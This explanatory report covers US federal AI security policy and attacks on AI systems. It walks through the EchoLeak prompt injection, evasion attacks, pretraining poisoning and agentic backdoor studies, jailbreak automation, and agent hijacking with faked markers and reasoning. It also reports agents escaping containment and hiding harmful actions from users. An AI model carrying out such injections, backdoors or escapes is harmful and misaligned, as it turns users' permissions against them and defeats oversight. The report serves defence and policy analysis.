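# Adversarial Misuse and AI Vulnerabilities in US Federal Policy

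## What federal policy means by AI misuse and AI vulnerabilities

United States federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) security deals with two kinds of risk. People can use a working AI system to do harm, and attackers can exploit weaknesses in a system to turn it against its owner or users.

A ransomware case from 2025 illustrates the risk from users. A hacker used Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, to write several variants of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Claude also helped with marketing and distribution, and the packages sold on dark web forums for $400 to $1,200, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic judged that the seller seemed to depend on AI for the development work.

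In the other kind of case, the user of the AI system is the victim. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that reads an employee's email and files to answer questions about them. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending the employee a single email. The email needed no malware, and the employee did not have to click on anything. It contained plain-text instructions that Copilot could read and follow when the employee later asked it a question. *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis named after the attack, explains that Microsoft had already given Copilot a filter against such hidden instructions. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft fixed it, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone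 had used it maliciously.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is a program that learned its behavior from examples, such as text, computer code and images, which are called its training data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Most leading companies therefore guard their weights closely, but some developers publish theirs, a practice the Trump administration encourages.

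An AI system is a model plus the software around it, such as a chat window, filters on its inputs and outputs, and a connection to a company's files. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, using tools to run code, send messages or change files with the permissions its owner has given it. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot leaked data just by reading text and answering questions. An agent with permission to send money or delete records could do more damage.

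The U.S. Code (2024) defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." This definition covers a bank's credit-scoring program as well as a chatbot. Much of the security policy of 2026 concerns a narrower group called frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time.

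### Misuse, vulnerability and malfunction

Misuse is the deliberate use of a working AI system to cause harm, usually to someone other than the user. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers six months in which the company disrupted a series of cyber operations that relied on Claude. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and individuals with political motives. Anthropic can only report what it detects on its own service, so the cases are weak evidence of how common misuse is overall.

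A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, its data or the software around it that an attacker can exploit. The federal reference work on the subject is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in a system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

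Malfunction is harm without an attacker. In 2026 AI agents broke out of the closed environments that were supposed to contain them and hacked into other computers. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and legal experts arguing over whether to hold the developers liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), consumer protection rules or some new law. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, shows the difficulty. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization." That description fits the ransomware seller well but is a poor fit for an agent that nobody told to hack anything, because the hacking law generally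 requires a person who meant to gain access.

Misuse and vulnerabilities overlap in practice. A jailbreak, for instance, is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks, are meant to prevent. The jailbreak exploits a vulnerability, and whatever the user then does with the answer is misuse. The government can respond by pressing the developer to strengthen the safeguards or by prosecuting the user. Incidents involving agents can be harder to classify. Suppose an email tricks one company's agent into attacking another company's network. The agent had a vulnerability and the email's sender committed a crime, but the company under attack might mistake the incident for a malfunction when it looks at its logs on the first day.

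Federal officials use the word "vulnerability" in two senses, which causes some confusion. In Executive Order 14409, issued in June, it refers to flaws in ordinary software, which AI models can help find and which defenders or criminals might find first. Elsewhere, as in the 2025 AI Action Plan, it often refers to weaknesses in AI systems themselves. The June order contains no rules on attacks like EchoLeak.

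### How the policy developed

- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Among much else, Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.
- January 2025: Trump rescinded the Biden order on January 20, the day he returned to office. Days later he gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan on AI, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025).
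- July 2025: The White House released the result, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23.
- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of the most cyber-capable models before their release.
- September 2026: On September 29 six AI companies signed a nonbinding safety accord with the President. The same day, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence" and say "Super Intelligence."

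Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" does not change what the policies cover. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies already covered by the statutory term "artificial intelligence". The order applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change statutes. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new name is most likely to be misunderstood because AI companies use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while an agency memo about "SI" may concern an ordinary chatbot. Agencies have mostly complied, though Giella found the old and new terms side by side on State and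 Energy Department pages.

A change of emphasis between the two presidents probably matters more than the change of name. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, toward AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Lawyers at the firm Steptoe had read the 2025 plan a little differently. They argued in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's concepts would be familiar to people who work on AI safety, and that the administration was pursuing some of the same concerns without using the phrase "AI safety."

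### The AI Action Plan's security aims

The Action Plan remains the broadest statement of what the administration wants on AI security. In its introduction The White House (2025) wrote that the country must prevent its advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and must watch for unforeseen risks. The plan then takes up vulnerabilities in a passage of its own. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025):

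> AI systems are susceptible to some classes of adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker crafts to make a model malfunction. The White House gave two examples: data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that the finished model misbehaves, and privacy attacks, which extract information that a model should not reveal. It accepted responsibility for ensuring that the systems the government relies on, above all for national security, are "protected against spurious or malicious inputs."

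The White House asked for more in "safety-critical or homeland security applications," where it wrote that all use of AI "should entail the use of secure-by-design, robust, and resilient AI systems." Secure by design means that the developer builds protection in from the start instead of leaving customers to add it. The White House also wanted these systems to detect shifts in their own performance and raise an alert at signs of an attack. Its examples of attacks were poisoning and "adversarial example attacks," which alter an input, often very slightly, so that a model produces a wrong output. The examples did not include prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a model processes, although Aim Labs had made EchoLeak public the month before.

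A section on incident response also covers malfunction, since it deals with what should happen "if systems fail", whether or not an attacker caused the failure. The White House recommended that federal playbooks for cyber incidents take account of AI, and that chief information security officers consult their agencies' chief AI officers. Other recommendations include a research program to make models more robust against attack, a center to share information about threats to AI, and evaluations of frontier models for their potential to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

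Outside readers disagreed about how significant this was. The free-market R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* praised the plan for treating cybersecurity as a "foundational priority" in all three of its parts. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* quoted Daniel Bardenstein, a former federal cybersecurity official, who saw a "fundamental blind spot" in the lack of a separate part on security and trust. The article also pointed out that the White House had not defined "safety-critical" and had proposed no new spending. The lack of new spending seems the more serious problem, because a definition can follow later, but small utilities and rural hospitals cannot run new defensive tools without money and staff. Steptoe's lawyers also noted that most of the safety measures were guidance, standards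 and voluntary evaluations.

### Whom each kind of instrument binds

Whether a federal policy obliges anyone to do anything depends largely on the legal form it takes.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | Officials and agencies of the executive branch |
| Agency guidance | Any agency; for government-wide management, the Office of Management and Budget | Agencies, when the guidance comes from the Office of Management and Budget; for private companies guidance is usually only advice |
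| Security standard | NIST | Federal agencies, where a statute or White House policy requires it; companies only if a contract or law says so |
| Binding directive | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Civilian executive agencies, with exceptions for national security systems |
| Contract clause | The agency that is buying | The company that signs, and often its subcontractors |
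| Export control | Chiefly the Commerce Department | Anyone who sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad or passes them on |
| Statute | Congress | Whomever the text covers, including private companies and individuals |

Presidents can issue and undo executive orders quickly, and the Biden order lasted less than fifteen months. Executive orders also have limited reach over private companies, and Trump narrowed it further in Executive Order 14409 by specifying that the model review must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Even so, the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress weigh that step against the order's voluntary approach.

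### What the main federal bodies do

The White House sets direction. The President signs the orders, and advisers such as the National Cyber Director and the assistant for science and technology coordinate the agencies that carry them out.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also part of the President's executive office, turns that direction into memoranda that tell agencies how to manage the risks of AI, how to buy it and who should be in charge of it. When Trump replaced Biden's AI policy in January 2025, he gave OMB 60 days to revise two of these memoranda, as the trade magazine Government Technology reported.

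NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, writes security standards but generally cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and arranges access to them with developers. The White House gave CAISI much of the security work in the Action Plan, including evaluating American frontier models and searching for backdoors in foreign ones. At the time, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the agencies could do this work, because NIST was losing AI and cybersecurity researchers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had laid off staff.

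The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks. It can order civilian agencies to fix a problem by a deadline, but it generally cannot order private companies to do so. CISA mostly offers advice, tools and warnings to the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department that also helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their advanced cyber capabilities. Three days after that order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the NSA, through its AI Security Center, and other national security bodies to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI technology.

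The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Of the bodies described here, it has the most direct authority over how companies treat their customers. It could pursue a company that misled customers about the security of an AI product. In the Action Plan, however, the White House called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation." Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told CyberScoop that companies could take such language as free rein to make harmful products.

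## Attacks on models and their training data

Because a model learns its behavior from data, attackers can tamper with that data, craft inputs that the finished model gets wrong, or query the model to extract private information. The federal government's common vocabulary for these methods is the NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which is voluntary guidance. The taxonomy is also the only publication listed for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), a project to adapt the government's standard security controls to AI.

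### How NIST sorts the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, such as a spam filter, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. An attack on either kind can happen during training or after deployment. The attacker may want to make the system unusable, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information. For generative AI they add a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system. A jailbreak therefore counts as an attack even though the attacker is a user of the system.

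Attacks range from white-box, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, to black-box, in which the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model whose developer has published the weights. Attacks developed on these models sometimes also work on closed models.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
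|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After deployment | Control over an input | A wrong output |
| Poisoning | During training | Control over some training data | A model that misbehaves |
| Membership inference and data recovery | After deployment | Answers from the model | Facts about the training data |
| Model extraction | After deployment | Answers from the model | A partial or approximate copy |
| Jailbreak | After deployment | Ordinary use of the model | Help that the safeguards should block |

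The taxonomy leaves out ordinary hacking of the computers on which a model runs. For example, it doesn't cover stealing a copy of the weights from a company's server, although this would give the thief full white-box access.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Call the input x. It is a list of numbers, or features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Call the correct answer y. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's output is. Training pushes the loss down, and the attacker looks for a change d that pushes it back up:

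> maximize L(x + d, y), where no feature changes by more than e

The limit e keeps the change small enough for people to overlook. An attacker with white-box access can calculate, for each feature, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by e in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step. Stronger attacks take many small steps and check after each one that the total change stays within the limit.

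A simple linear model shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose a program multiplies each of an image's 1,000 features by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.1. The attacker shifts every feature by 0.01, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative, so that every shift lowers the score. Together the shifts lower it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the program no longer answers "stop sign."

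If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is less than three steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Random noise of the same size would do far less damage, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1, random shifts would typically move the score by only about 0.03. A developer who tests a model with random noise could easily conclude that it is stable.

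Deep neural networks, which underlie most current AI, are not linear, and the reasons for their weakness are less clear. One possible explanation from Vassilev and colleagues is that image models rely on patterns that do not match what people perceive. Attackers with black-box access, who cannot see inside the model, can try variations of an input and watch how the answers change. Recent techniques for doing this typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. Attackers can also build the attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one.

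Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. ID.me, a face recognition service that several state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, when unemployment fraud was rising. People wore masks or presented pictures and videos of someone else. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. The formula is thus a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do than to what most attackers have done.

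Defenses against evasion have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen published defenses. Adversarial training, in which developers add attack examples labeled with the correct answers to the training data, has held up better. It requires a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, has also held up better. It can prove mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but only for some inputs and for limited changes.

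### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning corrupts a model during training, unlike evasion, which leaves the model unchanged. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its developer will usually notice in routine performance checks. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input.

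The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. Both systems kept learning from new data after their release.

Large language models, which generate text, are open to a different attack because their first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses huge amounts of text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Some datasets are only lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could use this method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Dataset publishers can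 counter this by issuing a digital fingerprint of each item, so that anyone who downloads the data can check whether it has changed.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

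The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each standard run used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

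The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much more random the model's output became. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase in randomness was far above the level at which text visibly breaks down. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, which for 250 documents ranged from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

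Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, so that a model would comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

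The study has important limits. Gibberish is a nuisance but of little use to an attacker, and the largest model was small compared with frontier models. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful and safe assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

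The institutions involved also emphasized different parts of the result. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* called more work on defenses "essential" as models become more capable. Anthropic agreed that defenses need work but described poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into a developer's dataset. The first argument is reasonable, but it depends on defenders actually inspecting the data and the model, and 250 documents among many millions are hard to find.

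A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor, which was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer, survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The success rate for a single attempt is lower. A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger and succeeded on 10.5% of prompts with the largest model.

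These rates required far more than 250 documents. At 0.1% of the training text, the poison came to roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, about as much text as Souly's 250 longer ones. In a single training run, that attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Its goal was harder than Souly's, and the model went through clean post-training afterward. The experiments do not show which of these differences mattered more. Either way, it would be a mistake to cite 250 as the number of documents needed to take over an agent.

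More worryingly, the backdoor was hard to detect. The poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on general tests, and without the trigger they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The most effective poison also looked like ordinary prose, which leaves little for an automated filter to detect. Attack success rose with model size throughout the range tested, but nobody has run this experiment at the scale of a frontier model.

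An attacker can also tamper with a model directly, rather than with its training data, then publish it for others to download. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that backdoors in such models can persist after the new owner fine-tunes them or gives them extra safety training. Compressing a model can also trigger harmful behavior. People often reduce the precision of a model's weights so that it will run on cheaper hardware, and researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but harmfully after compression.

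### Privacy attacks, copying and theft

Models retain traces of their training data, which attackers can use to infer whether a particular record was included. This is called membership inference. The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on records the model has seen, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was among them. This can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if a model's training data came from patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

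Attackers can sometimes recover training data from a language model. If they enter the opening words of a passage the model was trained on, it may produce the rest, including names, email addresses or phone numbers. Researchers have extracted fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue from its own output. Larger models tend to memorize more, and an attacker who already knows part of a text can extract more of it.

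Differential privacy, the main defense with a mathematical guarantee, adds a measured amount of randomness to a calculation. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε), where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. The Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, a factor of about 330 million. The actual protection may be much better than this worst case, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it is difficult to estimate. Organizations choose such high values because stronger privacy makes the results less accurate.

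Differential privacy protects the training data but does not stop anyone from copying the model. An attacker can copy a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a new model on them. This method cannot produce an exact copy, and even a model that matches the original on every input can require a prohibitive amount of computation. A competitor seldom needs such a close match, since a model that does nearly as well on the useful tasks is valuable enough. Carlini and colleagues also showed that carefully chosen queries could reveal one layer of weights from commercial language models. Companies can limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious patterns, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both.

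Stealing a model's weights is more serious than copying the model through its answers. The thief gets the original model, free of the developer's safeguards, and can use white-box methods to develop attacks on related models still in service. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy. Researchers have recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware running them, but for a large model, a break-in or a dishonest employee seems the more realistic danger. Ordinary computer security is the main defense against both.

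### Jailbreaks

Vassilev and colleagues trace most handmade jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. First, the objectives of following instructions and refusing harmful requests can conflict, and a user can phrase a harmful request so that the model complies. Second, safety training uses a much narrower range of examples than general training does, so a model may correctly interpret a request in an unusual form without identifying it as one to refuse.

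Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. One model writes prompts, the target responds, and another model checks whether the response is harmful. If the target's weights are public, an attacker can calculate an effective input in much the same way as in evasion. Some jailbreaks found on open models have also worked on closed ones, so a company that keeps its weights secret can still be vulnerable to attacks developed on other models.

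Developers respond by using several layers of safeguards and banning users who appear malicious. The layers are not fully independent, because a filter is often a language model too and may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

Measurements of these safeguards depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, a user who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Banning accounts helps partly because it reduces the number of attempts. For similar reasons, Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can do.

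Their overall judgment in March 2025, based on tests from 2024 and earlier, was that generative models remained "highly vulnerable" to such attacks. Developers have since replaced both the models and many of the safeguards, so the judgment is a weak guide to how hard it is to jailbreak a frontier model in late 2026. The two underlying weaknesses are more likely to have lasted than any particular attack success rate.

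### Why these flaws resist patching

Programmers can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting the code and sending out a patch. Whether this works for AI was a central question at a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) describes how AI vulnerabilities differ from traditional ones. They are hard to predict before training is complete because they arise from the interaction of data and training. Fixing one may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work, and sometimes no fix is feasible. A flaw may also exist only in one version of a model that changes often.

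Later evidence supports much of this, but some parts more strongly than others. The flaws are certainly statistical. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same poisoned agent could run the malicious command on one attempt and behave properly on the next. A tester who tries a reported attack once and sees nothing wrong therefore has little evidence that the flaw is absent.

The claim that AI flaws are hard to reproduce is only partly true. A single bad answer may be impossible to repeat, since language models usually generate text with some randomness. Attack methods can be much easier to reproduce. The gibberish backdoor worked on every model size that Souly and colleagues tried, across repeated training runs, and some evasion attacks and jailbreaks carry over from one model to another. Investigators can therefore often reproduce an attack's success rate over many attempts, even if they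 cannot reproduce a particular incident.

Whether retraining removes a backdoor depends on the kind of retraining. Additional training on clean data had almost no effect on the strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. Models that they trained from scratch without poison never produced the command. Starting again with clean data would therefore remove a backdoor, if the developer knew which documents to leave out and could afford to repeat the training. This remedy does not apply to jailbreaks and evasion, which do not depend on poisoned documents.

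The contrast with ordinary software is also easy to overstate. AI systems contain a lot of normal code that companies can patch quickly, as Microsoft did when it fixed the Copilot flaw behind EchoLeak. Musser and colleagues themselves wrote that organizations can analyze AI risks under existing security frameworks, with some extensions. But a developer that cannot fully remove a flaw will often keep the system online and try to limit the damage. Even deciding what counts as a flaw can be difficult. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun.

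### What NIST says mitigations cannot guarantee

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that current defenses are limited. The widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of proof, common in modern cryptography, that a system is secure under stated conditions. Developers adopt most defenses because they appear to work in tests, and a new attack may defeat them.

Some theoretical results suggest that better engineering will not fully protect models from attack. One is that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behavior. Training that makes the behavior rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Another result is that no filter based on a model can block every impermissible output. These results do not show that an attacker could find the right prompt in a reasonable time, so Vassilev and colleagues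 still see value in testing before release, which can make attacks require more effort than many attackers can manage.

Comparing defenses is difficult too. Researchers test them under different assumptions, and often only against known attacks, so a defense can look strong until someone designs an attack specifically for it. A defense may also reduce a model's accuracy or fairness, and there is usually no mathematically best way to balance these against security.

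The practical advice is therefore to build systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. For example, a model that reads material from strangers should not also have unrestricted access to sensitive files. NIST leaves each organization to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

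## Attacks on AI agents

Attackers can also use prompt injection, the method behind EchoLeak, against agents. Federal evaluators call it agent hijacking when the injection makes an agent take harmful actions with its own tools and permissions.

### How a hijacking works

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test scenario with an assistant that manages email:

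1. The user asks the agent to check for urgent messages.
2. The agent calls its email tool, which returns the text of recent messages. One of them looks like marketing but contains an attacker's instructions.
3. The software around the model adds this text to the same stream that already holds the user's request.
4. The model treats the attacker's instructions as part of its task. It marks an email about a contract deadline as read, using the access its user gave it.
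5. The agent gives the user an ordinary-looking summary that leaves out the deadline.

The attacker never logs in to the account, and the mail server receives a valid command from an authorized program, so defenses against intruders have little to detect. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The agent's logs would record what happened, but they are often too long and complex for a person to check.

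Attackers can plant instructions almost anywhere an agent reads, including web pages, product reviews and comments in computer code. Anthropic (2026) described two less obvious routes in a March filing to the federal government. Many agents keep notes between sessions, so an attacker can get a malicious note saved, and the agent may act on it long after any filter checked the original document. Agents also use tools that other companies host, and a tool's operator can change what the tool returns after the user has approved it. Downloaded add-ons are also a risk. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' comment *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the security firm Koi found 824 malicious or unauthorized add-ons among about 10,700 on one marketplace.

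### Why models confuse instructions with data

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent's tools return as one sequence of tokens, and it generates each new token from the whole sequence. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, treats this as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

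Databases have a similar weakness. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type in a command of their own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no separate channel. Developers insert markers to show where the user's turn begins or a tool's output ends, and they train models to give some sources priority over others. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the rest of the input, and the model has only learned from examples to follow them, so it may fail to do so when an input is unlike those examples.

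Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied took advantage of this by faking markers, messages from the user and passages of the model's reasoning. Attempts with faked reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time, the highest rate among the 27 techniques the researchers identified.

A strict rule against following instructions in outside material would make agents much less useful. A user may want an agent to install a program by following its manual, or to handle the requests in an inbox. The agent then has to follow some strangers' instructions and ignore others, depending on what its user would want. According to FDD, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate.

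### The AgentDojo tests

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured agent hijacking with AgentDojo, a public benchmark from researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the user gives the agent a legitimate task. While working on it, the agent encounters text directing it to perform a harmful task, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent completes that task. The agent CAISI tested ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

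The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside, so the results did not depend on tailoring an attack to a particular task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they were not designed for them.

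The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11% had reflected only its resistance to older attacks.

CAISI also tested whether repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed. It chose five attacks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

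That is much less than simple probability would suggest. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be:

> 1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ = 1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 0.9999999993

If every attempt independently had a 57% chance of success, all 25 attempts would fail in only about one case in 1.5 billion. In CAISI's tests, all 25 failed in about a fifth of cases, so the chance of success must vary a great deal from case to case. For example, if attacks succeeded 71.25% of the time on four of five tasks and never on the fifth, the average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and almost exactly 80% after 25. The differences between CAISI's actual tasks were less clear-cut, but attacks succeeded far more often than average on some and far less often on others.

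An average rate is therefore misleading, because it makes the resistant tasks look breakable with a few more attempts and the vulnerable ones look safer than they are. It also counts a harmless email the same as a theft of files. CAISI was especially concerned about attacks that made an agent download and run a malicious program, which often succeeded and could enable many other attacks.

Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, shows the same pattern at lower rates. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, a strong attack got through its defenses 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Repetition helps attackers a lot, but here too some targets withstood all 100 attempts.

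### Results from 2026

The largest published set of results comes from a competition that Gray Swan held in late 2025 with AI companies and government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues analyzed the results in March 2026. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply.

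Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Companies whose models were tested helped write the paper, but participants did not know which model they were attacking, so the ranking is less likely to reflect favoritism.

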